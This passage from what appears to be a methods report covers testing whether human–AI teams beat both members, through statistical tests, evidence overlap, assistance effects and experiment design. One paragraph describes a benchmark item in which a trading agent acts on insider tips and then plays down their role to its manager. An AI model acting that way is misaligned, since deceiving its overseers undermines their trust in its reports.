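In a later paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same group (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this double counting removes complementarity. They assume a question with two equally likely answers and a pool of clues, each a normally distributed signal of the truth. The human and the AI each see some of the clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has. The human adds up both sets of evidence, giving the AI's evidence a weight that represents trust.

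The team can do worse than its better member if the person ignores the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, but not if they account for it and weight the evidence correctly. The table applies the formulas to a person who is right 75% of the time alone, gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | AI accuracy at which the team beats both members |
|---|---|
| 50% | below 80.5% |
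| 90% | between 72.7% and 75.8% |
| 100% | none |

Above the upper limit, the AI alone does better than the team. In the middle row, advice from an AI that is less than 72.7% accurate makes the person less accurate, because it adds too little new information to make up for the double counting. If the person gives the AI's evidence half weight, a weak AI can hurt only when the overlap exceeds 75%, instead of 50% with full weight. But when half of its clues are shared, a strong AI then outperforms the team above 78.9% accuracy instead of 80.5%.

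The group's own data suggest that double counting was not the main problem in practice. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers to multiple-choice questions by 315 online workers, who answered alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, the team scored 85.1% and the AI alone 88.4%. With Llama the two were statistically indistinguishable, at 79.5% and 78.7%. (The AI scores are much higher than those Riedl and Weidmann reported for the same models, probably in part because Kong and colleagues kept only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer.)

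The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the workers gave the AI's evidence about 28% of the ideal weight. At that weight, double counting could make people perform worse than they do alone only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The data rule out the possibility that the workers ignored the overlap completely, but don't show how much of it they noticed. Like the knee radiologists, these workers lost accuracy mostly by giving good advice too little weight. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that followed it in 92% raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI alone.

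### How assistance can shrink the room

The room for gain on a task can vary with the advice people get, because advice changes which errors they make. Shi and colleagues collected answers to the same items from raters with two kinds of help. In "Top-N", raters chose among up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. In "iterative subtask delegation", Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

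Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On items the model got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with subtasks. The assisted rows below follow from these figures.

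| Human answers | AI | Human accuracy | AI accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 12.7 |
| Top-N | Sonnet | 61.7% | 65.3% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1 |
| Unaided | Gemini | 62.5% | 63.4% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 13.2 |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 63.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 6.9 |

Both kinds of help removed nearly half of the room for gain from routing. That loss may be worthwhile with subtasks, because raters who had them scored about one point higher than Gemini alone and two points higher than unaided raters. The assistance itself may therefore have produced a small complementarity effect. Top-N reduced the room for gain without raising overall accuracy.

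The raters' choices suggest how this happened. The interface hid Sonnet's ranking, but when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. With subtasks, raters had little left to contribute. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

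In one Liar's Bench item, a trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips, then tells its manager about the tips but plays down their role. The reference answer is "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Top-N showed both answers, with a rationale for each, and all three assisted raters chose "deceptive". They were less confident on average than the unaided raters.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies with different people answering each dataset, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the fall could be due to who took part. But weaker raters would probably have done worse on all kinds of items, and the assisted raters did better where the model was right. The comparison between the two methods is less informative because each method used only one model. The assistants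 had no web search on CulturalBench, just as on the fact-finding questions, where this handicapped them. Some of their advice may therefore have been worse than the answers used to score the AI.

Anyone who plans to route cases to assisted people should therefore measure opportunity and risk using the answers people give with assistance. Using unaided answers would have overstated the room for gain by 5.6 points for Top-N and 6.3 points for subtasks. The routing rules that Shi and colleagues tried achieved little of the possible gain in any condition.

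## Testing that the team beats both

A common definition of complementarity, which Ferrario summarizes, compares only observed errors, so one extra right answer in a thousand cases is enough to meet it. To make a claim about cases outside the sample, an evaluator assumes the claim is false (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption only if the data would be improbable under it.

For complementarity, the null hypothesis H₀ is that the team fails to beat at least one member, and the alternative H₁ is that it beats both:

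H₀: team ≤ human or team ≤ AI

H₁: team > human and team > AI

These scores are for the whole population of cases and people, so H₀ means the true complementarity effect is zero or less. Because H₀ joins its two halves with "or", an evaluator has to rule out both to reject it.

### The min test

The standard procedure is the min test:

1. Choose a significance threshold α before seeing the data, for example 0.025.
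2. Compare the team with the human alone, and divide the difference by its standard error to get a z value.
3. Do the same for the team and the AI alone.
4. Take the smaller z value. If it exceeds the critical value for α, which is 1.96 when α is 0.025, conclude that the team beats both.

The last step is the same as requiring the larger of the two p-values to be below α. Both comparisons are one-sided, so only a lead for the team counts as evidence against H₀. The evaluator can use any valid test for each comparison, such as a t-test when the measure is profit or time.

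When each answer is simply right or wrong and the decision-makers worked on the same cases, the usual choice is McNemar's test. It counts each discordant case as a gain if the team was right and as a loss if the member was. If the two were equally accurate, gains and losses would behave like heads and tails, whose difference in n tosses has a standard deviation of √n. So

z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

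In one of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, for example, clinicians judged the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in 30 endoscopy cases, before and after seeing a simulated AI's advice. Over 4,336 ratings, the clinicians' first judgements were right 82.6% of the time, the AI's advice 80.0% and the clinicians' final decisions 84.2%.

| Comparison | Gains | Losses | Team's lead | z | One-sided p |
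|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and human | 226 | 156 | 1.6 points | 3.6 | 0.0002 |
| Team and AI | 546 | 360 | 4.3 points | 6.2 | below 0.000001 |

The smaller z value is 3.6, so the team passes the min test easily. But this calculation treats all 4,336 ratings as independent, even though each case was rated about 145 times. Ratings of the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so correcting for this would probably reduce both z values, perhaps by a lot.

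The formula is an approximation that works poorly with few discordant cases. For the earlier example of 15 gains and 5 losses, it gives z = 2.24 and a two-sided p-value of 0.025, while counting the coin-toss outcomes exactly gives 0.041. With so few cases, the exact p-value is easy to calculate, so there is no reason to use the approximation.

Exact counting also shows when a lead is too small to pass, however many items the team gained and lost. Xu and colleagues found that routing between people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 69.3% on 952 test items, a net gain of four items. The lowest possible p comes from four gains and no losses, and it is 0.0625, the chance that four fair coins all land heads. With more discordant items and the same net gain, p would be higher. At a threshold of 0.025, a team needs a net gain of at least six cases over each member.

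### Why each comparison can use the full threshold

The min test doesn't need a lower threshold, although evaluators often use one when they run more than one test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests, which would mean 0.0125 for each comparison here.

To see why, suppose H₀ is true because the team is no better than the AI. The evaluator can wrongly conclude that the team beats both only if the comparison with the AI is significant. That comparison is a valid test at level α, so this happens with probability at most α. Requiring the team to beat the human significantly as well cannot make the mistake more likely. If the team is no better than the human, the same argument applies to the comparison with the human. If it is no better than either, both comparisons must give false positives, so the chance of a false conclusion is again at most α.

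The argument doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, which matters because they share the team's score. It also works for larger teams. A team of two people and an AI would have to pass three comparisons, each at the full α.

A correction is necessary when passing any one test would be enough to claim success. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) works through this case for drug trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on each of two independent outcomes, and either counts as success, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.975², or about 5%. With ten outcomes, it is about 22%. An evaluator who announced a success whenever the team beat either the human or the AI would have the same problem.

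*Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) explains the two kinds of procedure, which have confusingly similar names. In an intersection-union test, such as the min test, every component test must pass, and each uses the full α. In a union-intersection test, only one component test has to pass, and each needs a threshold below α.

Xu and colleagues applied a Holm correction to their comparisons with the human alone and the AI alone, which made the test stricter than necessary. Holm's method compares the smallest of k p-values with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), and so on. With two comparisons, it only adds to the min test the requirement that the smaller p-value be below α/2. The test becomes even stricter if the evaluator includes other comparisons in the same correction.

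### From combination drugs to human–AI teams

The min test comes from trials of pills that combine two drugs. A US rule dating from 1975, reprinted in the Office of the Federal Register's *Title 21 Food and Drugs* (2015), allows such a combination when "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects". A pill containing drugs A and B therefore has to do better than either drug alone, because otherwise patients would be taking a second drug without benefit. Buchheister and Lehmacher report in *Multiple testing procedures for identifying desirable dose combinations in bifactorial designs* that European guidance sets a similar requirement for the balance of benefits and risks.

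The US rule does allow a component that serves another purpose, such as making the main drug safer or harder to abuse. Similarly, augmentation can be enough for a team where the law requires a human decision.

The drug rule led to trials with three groups of patients, one for each drug and one for the combination. Gibson and Overall (1989), in *The superiority of a drug combination over each of its components*, describe the usual analysis as separate tests of the combination against each drug. Saha, Brannath and Bornkamp (2019), in *Testing multiple dose combinations in clinical trials*, credit Laska and Meisner and Snapinn (1987) with first working out the problem for a single combination.

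Laska and Meisner (1989), in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, also proved that, under mild conditions, the min test is the best monotone test at level α, regardless of how the two comparisons are correlated. A test is monotone if a larger lead over either rival can never turn a pass into a failure.

Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a more powerful test for normally distributed data. It has the same maximum error rate and is always more likely to detect a real advantage. Given Laska and Meisner's result, such a test can't be monotone, so a team will pass with some results when it would have failed with a larger lead. That would be difficult to defend to anyone deciding whether to use the team.

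### When all three perform alike

The min test's false-positive rate can be far below α. Suppose the team, the human and the AI are equally accurate. The team then passes only if both comparisons come out significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of this at α = 0.025 would be 0.025², or 1 in 1,600.

In practice, a lucky team score helps in both comparisons. When the three scores come from separate samples of equal size, the correlation between the comparisons is 0.5, and the chance of passing both is about 0.5%, a fifth of the nominal 2.5%. The test is conservative here, so it also misses more real but small advantages. Drug trials that must show an effect on two outcomes face the same trade-off. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials* notes that such trials need no correction for multiple tests but may be more likely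 to miss a benefit.

The evaluator has to keep the usual cut-off of 1.96 because nobody knows the true gap between the human and the AI, and the test has to allow for the worst case. Saha and colleagues identify the worst case for the min test as the one where the combination ties with one component and is vastly better than the other. For example, if the team is exactly as good as the AI and the human is far behind, the team is almost certain to pass the comparison with the human, so the false-positive rate depends on the comparison with the AI. That rate is exactly 2.5% with a cut-off of 1.96, but 8.4% with a cut-off of 1.38. Lowering the cut-off to about 1.38 would raise the false-positive rate to 2.5% when all three are equal, but the evaluator can't assume that they are.

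### Easier tests that don't establish complementarity

Comparing the team with the human alone tests for augmentation. A team can beat the average of its two members without beating the better one, because the average lies below the better member by half the gap between them. In another study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians looked for inflammatory lesions in the small bowel, and the final decisions were right in 80.3% of 4,480 ratings. The table compares the team with each benchmark, again treating the ratings as independent.

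| Benchmark | Accuracy | Team's lead | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 77.7% | +2.6 points | 7.2 |
| Average of human and AI | 79.3% | +1.1 points | 3.0 |
| AI alone | 80.8% | −0.5 points | −0.8 |

The first two comparisons are highly significant, but the AI alone scored higher than the team. A team can pass those two comparisons without correcting any of the AI's errors if people follow the AI more than half the time when they would have been wrong on their own.

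A subtler mistake is to pick whichever member scored higher and treat its score as a known number. This causes two errors in opposite directions.

The first is a bias from picking the winner. Suppose the human and the AI are equally accurate and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(human, AI) = (human + AI)/2 + |human − AI|/2

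The average of the two scores is unbiased, but the distance between them is never negative, so adding half of it to the average biases the higher score upward. The difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. If the members are equally accurate and the difference is normally distributed, the distance averages about 0.8 standard errors, or 2.3 points. The higher score therefore exceeds the members' true accuracy by about 1.1 points on average, and a team that is as good as both appears 1.1 points worse than the higher-scoring member. The bias is smaller if the members tend to succeed on the same cases, because their scores then rise and fall together. It also shrinks as the true gap between them grows, because chance is then less likely to change which one scores higher.

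The second error is to ignore the baseline's uncertainty. If the team's score also has a standard error of 2 points, an evaluator who treats the baseline as known will call a lead of 3.92 points significant, because it is 1.96 times the team's standard error. But the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the lead is only 1.39 standard errors.

When the human, the model and the team are equally good, the two errors happen to cancel almost exactly, and the false-positive rate is about 2.5%. When the team only matches its better member and the other member is far worse, the selection bias disappears but the missing uncertainty remains, so the rate rises to about 8%. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can't rely on the errors cancelling.

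Comparing the team with only the higher-scoring member works if the evaluator includes the uncertainty in both scores and the two comparisons have equal standard errors. The smaller lead then has the smaller z value, so the comparison is equivalent to the min test. With unequal standard errors, the two tests can disagree. Suppose a team leads the AI by 5 points with a standard error of 2, and leads the human by 6 points with a standard error of 4 because few people took part. The z values are 2.5 and 1.5. The evaluator would compare the team with the AI, which has the higher observed score, but the team fails the min test because of the comparison with the human.

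A fixed baseline is more defensible if its uncertainty is very small. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* treats the AI's score in each stock-ordering game as fixed, but the experimenters ran the language model 100 times per game to average out its randomness. They also tested the team against each member separately, with one-sided p-values of 0.00025 against people without the language model and 0.000009 against the AI without people. The larger is the p-value for the min test, so the claim of complementarity holds without the fixed baseline. The evidence applies to new players of these three games, since the games did not vary.

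### Choosing the threshold

According to the FDA guidance, the most widely used thresholds are 0.05 for two-sided tests and 0.025 for one-sided tests. For a team that is ahead, these thresholds are equivalent, because a two-sided test splits its 5% equally between the two directions. A one-sided test at 0.05 is looser, with a critical value of 1.645 instead of 1.96.

The difference can decide a result. The knee radiologists improved on their own first answers in 47 cases and did worse in 32, which gives z = 1.69. That is significant in a one-sided test at 0.05 (p = 0.046) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.09). An evaluator who chose between them after seeing the data could get either answer. (The radiologists fail the min test at any of these thresholds, because their final decisions were less accurate than the AI.)

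There is a good case for a stricter threshold when true complementarity is rare. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teams tested really beat both members, and the test detects 80 of them. At a one-sided threshold of 0.025, up to 22 or 23 of the other 900 could also pass, so up to 22% of the passing teams would be false positives. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same amount of data, about 59 of the 100 teams that beat both members would pass, along with at most 4 or 5 of the others. The share of false positives would fall to 7% or less, but the test would miss 21 more of the teams that beat both members. These shares are upper limits because many of the 900 would be clearly worse than one member and have almost no chance of passing.

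An evaluator who tests many team designs and reports the most successful also needs a correction, because the full-α argument covers only one team.

### Estimating the smaller gain

The true complementarity effect is the smaller of the team's true gains over the human alone and over the AI alone, and an evaluator can put confidence limits on it.

The lower limit follows the same logic as the min test. The evaluator calculates a one-sided 97.5% lower limit for each gain and takes the smaller one. In the ulcerative colitis study, the gain over the human is 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.45, so its lower limit is 1.6 − 1.96 × 0.45, or 0.7 points. The lower limit for the gain over the AI is 2.9 points. The evaluator can state with 97.5% confidence that the complementarity effect is at least 0.7 points, if the ratings really were independent. The two limits need no correction, because the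 statement can be wrong only if the limit for the truly smaller gain is too high.

The upper limit does need a correction. Taking the smaller of two upper limits gives a wrong answer if either one is too low, so the chance of error can nearly double. Using 98.75% limits instead of 97.5% limits solves this. For the colitis study, the interval for the effect then runs from 0.7 to 2.6 points.

This is more useful than a p-value to someone deciding whether the team justifies its cost. If the team needs a gain of at least 1 point to justify its cost, the evaluator can build that into the null hypothesis by subtracting 1 point from each lead before dividing by the standard error. The FDA guidance describes the same adjustment for trials that must show some minimum effect. The colitis team's lead over the human is then 0.6 points and z is 1.4, so the team fails this test. The evaluator can still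 conclude that the team beats both members, but not that it does so by at least 1 point.

### Bootstrapping the effect

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. An evaluator draws a new sample of cases or people from the original one, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator does this thousands of times and recalculates the complementarity effect each time to see how much it varies. The method is popular because it needs no formula for the standard error, which helps with unusual measures. The inventory experiment's p-value of 0.0001 came from resampling its players 10,000 times, and it is the smallest nonzero value that 10,000 resamples can give.

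The method works poorly when the two members are nearly tied. Each resample treats whichever member scored higher in it as the "better member", which adds the bias from picking the winner a second time. If the members' observed scores are equal and their errors are independent, with a standard error of 2 points each, the resampled baseline is on average 1.1 points above the observed one. The resampled effects then centre 1.1 points below the effect in the original data, which may itself be too low for the same reason.

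A simple bootstrap test, which takes the share of resamples with an effect of zero or less as the p-value, is therefore stricter than the min test. It counts a resample against the team if either the human or the AI alone does at least as well as the team. Suppose each comparison has a one-sided p-value of 0.02, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The team passes the min test at the 0.025 level, but the bootstrap p-value would be about 0.037, because some resamples have only the human matching or beating the team and others only the AI. An easy fix is to bootstrap the two gains separately and apply the min test to the results.

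Saha and colleagues use the bootstrap differently, to make the test less conservative. Translated to human–AI teams, their method first estimates the three scores under the assumption that the team only equals its better member. It then simulates 5,000 datasets from those estimates and counts how often the smaller test statistic exceeds the observed one. If the members look close, the critical value falls below 1.96, and the test detects real advantages more often. But if the members look tied by chance when one is really well ahead, the critical value will be too low. Saha and colleagues found that the error rate could exceed α in small samples, where evaluators would most want the extra power.

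### The probability that the team is best

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the team beats both members. It requires a prior, which describes how plausible different scores were before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution for the three true scores. The evaluator can draw, say, 10,000 sets of scores from this distribution and count how often the team's score is the highest. If that happens in 9,700 sets, the posterior probability that the team beats both is 97%.

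This calculation accounts for uncertainty about which member is better, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one. If the prior treats the team, the human and the AI alike, the team has only a one-in-three chance of being best before the analyst sees any data. A prior that gives complementarity a 50% chance therefore already favours the team over each member.

The threshold matters as much here as in the min test. Suppose the team leads each member by one standard error of the difference, the comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and the prior is nearly flat. The probability that the team is best is then about 75%, although the p-value for the min test is 0.16. Someone who has to choose one of the three arrangements today, with equal costs, could reasonably choose the team, but should require a higher probability before announcing that the team beats both members. Purdue University's lecture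 notes *Hypothesis Testing* give 0.99 as an example of a cut-off for rejecting a null hypothesis this way.

With a nearly flat prior, the posterior probability that the team is not best is close to the simple bootstrap p-value, so requiring a 97.5% posterior probability that the team is best is slightly stricter than the min test at 0.025. An informative prior can change the result considerably when data are scarce. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, teams on average did worse than their better member. A sceptic who expects the same of most teams would need a larger observed lead to reach the same probability.

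## Designing the experiment and deciding its size

A team can pass the min test for reasons unrelated to teamwork. If the people who worked with the AI happened to be better at the task, or had seen the cases before, they could outscore both baselines even if the AI's advice was useless. The experimental design has to rule out such explanations.

Most of the difficulty is in comparing people with and without AI advice, because the AI-alone score only requires running the AI on the same cases. An evaluator can compare separate groups of people, the same people on different cases, or each person's answers to the same case before and after seeing the advice.

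### Separate groups

In the simplest design, the evaluator randomly assigns each person to work either with the AI or without it. The difference between the group averages estimates how much the average would change if everyone had the AI instead of no one. Because each person works in only one condition, nothing they learn in it can carry over to the other.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) compared separate groups of people making hiring decisions. Unaided people got about 70% right, and people advised by an ordinary predictive algorithm got about 76%. Groups advised by algorithms better suited to complementing human decisions did significantly better than both the unaided people and the algorithm alone.

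This design's weakness is that even randomly assigned groups differ in ability by chance. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across people and each group has 50 people, the difference between the groups has a standard error of at least 2 points, which is as large as many of the gains the evaluator hopes to detect. Giving everyone a short test without AI beforehand lets the evaluator adjust for some of the differences in ability.

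### The same people on different cases

In a crossover, each person works both with and without the AI, so differences in ability cancel out. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) describes a crossover in which 107 radiologists each read 60 chest X-ray cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without AI, and with or without the patient's history. The conditions came in random order. Nobody saw a case twice, so the design identifies the average effect of the AI but not how it changed a particular radiologist's decision on a particular case.

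People may improve with practice or get bored, so half should start with the AI and half without it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in knee X-rays in two sessions, 28 days apart. By one set of reference labels, the odds of a right answer were 24% lower in the second session. But about as many students started with the AI as without it, so adjusting for the decline hardly changed the estimated effect of the AI.

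Balancing doesn't remove carry-over, in which working in one condition changes how people perform in the next. Suppose using the AI teaches people something that later raises their unaided accuracy by 4 points. If half the people use the AI first, the unaided average rises by 2 points and the measured gain shrinks by 2. Baltay and colleagues found no significant carry-over, but their check compared 27 students with 24 and could have missed a sizeable effect. Using only the first session avoids carry-over but turns the experiment back into one with separate groups.

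Randomly switching the AI on and off between cases makes this worse. Suppose advice helps by 6 points when it is new but by only 2 once people are used to it. If people have it on half their cases and become half as used to it, the experiment will measure a gain of about 4 points, twice the gain from permanent use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes in behaviour.

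One proposed design gives some people the AI throughout, gives others no access, and has the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. Comparing new users with long-term ones shows the effect of habituation. Comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it shows whether using it has improved or eroded their own skill. The design needs more people because fewer of them contribute to the main comparison.

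Many crossovers have people judge the same cases twice, so that differences in difficulty cancel out as well. Memory of the first judgement may then improve the second. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 radiology experiments open to this problem, and 15 of them showed conditions in an order that could favour one over another. The median gap between viewings was 14 days. Earlier studies they cite found that memory for images was slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and that people had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. However, participants may drop out during long gaps. In the knee study, 17 of the 68 students who enrolled missed the second session.

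### Deciding, then revising

In the third design, a person answers a case, sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. All seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used this sequence. Ability and difficulty cancel out because the same person answers the same case twice, and memory causes no bias because people are supposed to remember their first answer. The knee study's AI session included this sequence. After seeing the advice, students corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 59 right answers to wrong ones, a gain of 4.9 percentage points over 2,550 decisions.

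Some of the gain in such a sequence may come from reviewing the case a second time. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, notes this problem in the radiology dataset that Yu and colleagues used, where 35 radiologists got the AI only on their second review of 50 cases. In Campagner and colleagues' colorectal study, the endoscopists changed 245 wrong answers to right ones after receiving advice that was also wrong, and the second look seems a more likely explanation than the advice. A control group that reviews its answers without advice would separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the advice.

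The first answer may also differ from a truly unaided one, because people who know that help is coming may try less hard, or a more demanding interface may make them more careful. In the knee study, accuracy was 60.4% both for first answers in the AI session and for answers in the session without AI, so neither effect seems to have mattered much there.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also change the final decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, and others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. If an evaluation has people answer first, the team's score may therefore not apply to a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the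 start.

The sequence fails altogether when early decisions affect later ones, as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* points out. Suppose a player would have ordered 100 coats alone but orders 60 after seeing the advice. Only 60 coats arrive, and the next decision starts from that stock. By the end of the game, the evaluator has a list of first answers, but the player gave the later ones in situations that earlier advice helped create, so the evaluator can't tell what profit the player would have made alone. Replaying the game without AI wouldn't help, because the player now knows the demand. The experimenters therefore gave each player three different games and randomly assigned a different form of help to each.

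### A procedure

For single-step decisions, the following procedure deals with most of these problems:

1. Define the population of cases and sample from it at random. If rare cases need extra weight, record how much, so that the final scores can reflect the real mix.
2. Fix the reference answers before seeing any results. If people have to score open-ended answers, hide from them who or what produced each one.
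3. Split the cases at random into sets A and B. Half the people judge A with the AI and B without it, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, let half the people start with the AI, and shuffle the cases for everyone.
4. Run the AI on every case, including those that people judge without it, and save its answers. Score the same answers that people saw as advice.
5. Before collecting data, publish a plan that names the main measure, both comparisons, the threshold, the sample size, and the rules for excluding people and handling missing or ambiguous cases.

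The fourth step can work even where the AI isn't allowed to make decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of cases. The researchers had the algorithm's recommendation for every case but couldn't score them all directly, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. The randomisation still identifies the difference in error rates between the judge with and without the assessment, but it gives only a range for the algorithm alone. The assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone tended to do worse.

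The knee study shows why the plan should come first. Its researchers did not register the study, and they scored the students against two sets of labels. One set came from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. The other came from a radiologist and two residents, who did not see the original labels, the AI's predictions or the students' answers. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to label, and the main analysis excluded them. The last column, added here, gives the complementarity effect in percentage points.

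| Reference labels | Images | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Complementarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 70.0% | 65.3% | −4.7 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 80.8% | +2.4 |

The same decisions show complementarity with one set of labels but not with the other. The +2.4 is not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.18). Even with the panel's labels, averaging the accuracy on diseased and healthy knees would put the AI ahead again, at 85.7% against the team's 81.0%. Baltay and colleagues reported both sets of results, but less scrupulous researchers could have reported only the set they preferred. It is also not obvious which labels are better, because the panel's members often disagreed with one another.

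### Many readers, many cases

The most developed version of these designs is the multi-reader multi-case study, used in medical imaging. In its fully crossed form, every reader judges every case in every condition. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, good studies use typical readers and patients from the relevant clinical population. The readers don't know who is ill or how common the disease is, they see the cases in random order, and they often wait at least a month before reading the same case again.

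Hiding the prevalence matters because disease is often far more common in these studies than in a clinic. Half of the 500 cases in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, for example, were malignant. That makes sensitivity easier to measure with a manageable number of cases, but overall accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to accuracy in screening.

Because readers and cases both vary, a study needs enough of each. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) shows the trade-off between the number of readers and the number of cases, using data from five radiologists who judged two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a random ill patient as more suspicious than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The table gives the number of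 cases needed for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) if the true difference in area is 0.05.

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

An evaluator can use the same method to compare reading with and without AI, although the numbers will depend on the pilot data.

If the conclusion only has to cover the five readers in the study, 126 cases are enough, rather than 213. A hospital testing its own radiologists might accept this narrower conclusion. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general.

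They also calculate that a study needs more readings to achieve the same power when each condition has different readers. Eight readers who judge 134 cases in both conditions produce 2,144 readings, whereas separate groups need 20 readers in total, 135 cases and 2,700 readings. When a fully crossed study is too much work for each reader, the evaluator can divide readers and cases into blocks and have each reader judge only the cases in one block. This reduces the readings per person but requires more cases overall.

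### Practice and feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded the designs of the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. The typical study had one session with no practice and never told people whether they were right. The median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies gave people feedback on whether they were right, and none varied it experimentally.

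A study that gives participants no practice measures how well people work with an AI they have just started using. That is reasonable for a tool people will use once, but a hospital that plans to use an AI for years needs to know how the team performs after practice. The evaluator can have participants practice on separate cases until their performance levels off, or record how the gain changes from trial to trial, which an average over all trials would not show.

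Feedback during the test should match what people would get at work. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient. The unaided group should get the same practice and feedback, or the comparison will mix the effects of practice and feedback with the effect of the AI. If people will judge the same cases again in the other condition, researchers have to withhold feedback until the end, because it would give away the answers.

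### How many cases a paired comparison needs

Suppose the team and one of its members answer the same n independent cases. Let g be the team's true gain in accuracy over that member, and d the share of discordant cases, where only one of the two is right. The difference on each case is +1 if only the team is right, −1 if only the member is right, and 0 otherwise. These differences have mean g and variance d − g², which is close to d when the gain is small. The standard error of the measured gain is therefore about √(d/n).

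For a significant result, the measured gain has to exceed a certain number of standard errors, z for the threshold. Measured gains scatter around g, so g must lie above that cut-off by a further margin, z for power, if the experiment is to succeed as often as planned:

g = (z for the threshold + z for power) × √(d/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z for the threshold + z for power)² × d / g²

At a two-sided threshold of 5%, the first z is 1.96. The second is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Suppose the team gains 2 points and 12% of cases are discordant, so that only the team is right on 7% and only the member on 5%. Then

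80% power: n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 2,350

90% power: n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 3,150

The next table shows how quickly the numbers change, with approximate figures for 80% power.

| Discordant share | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,200 | 190 |
| 12% | 9,400 | 2,350 | 380 |
| 24% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 750 |

Without pairing, detecting an improvement from 80% to 82% would take about 6,000 cases for the team and another 6,000 for the member.

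*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, uses the same relation in reverse to find the smallest gain a test would detect 80% of the time. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain between systems that seldom differed was more informative than a 3.5-point gain between systems that often differed.

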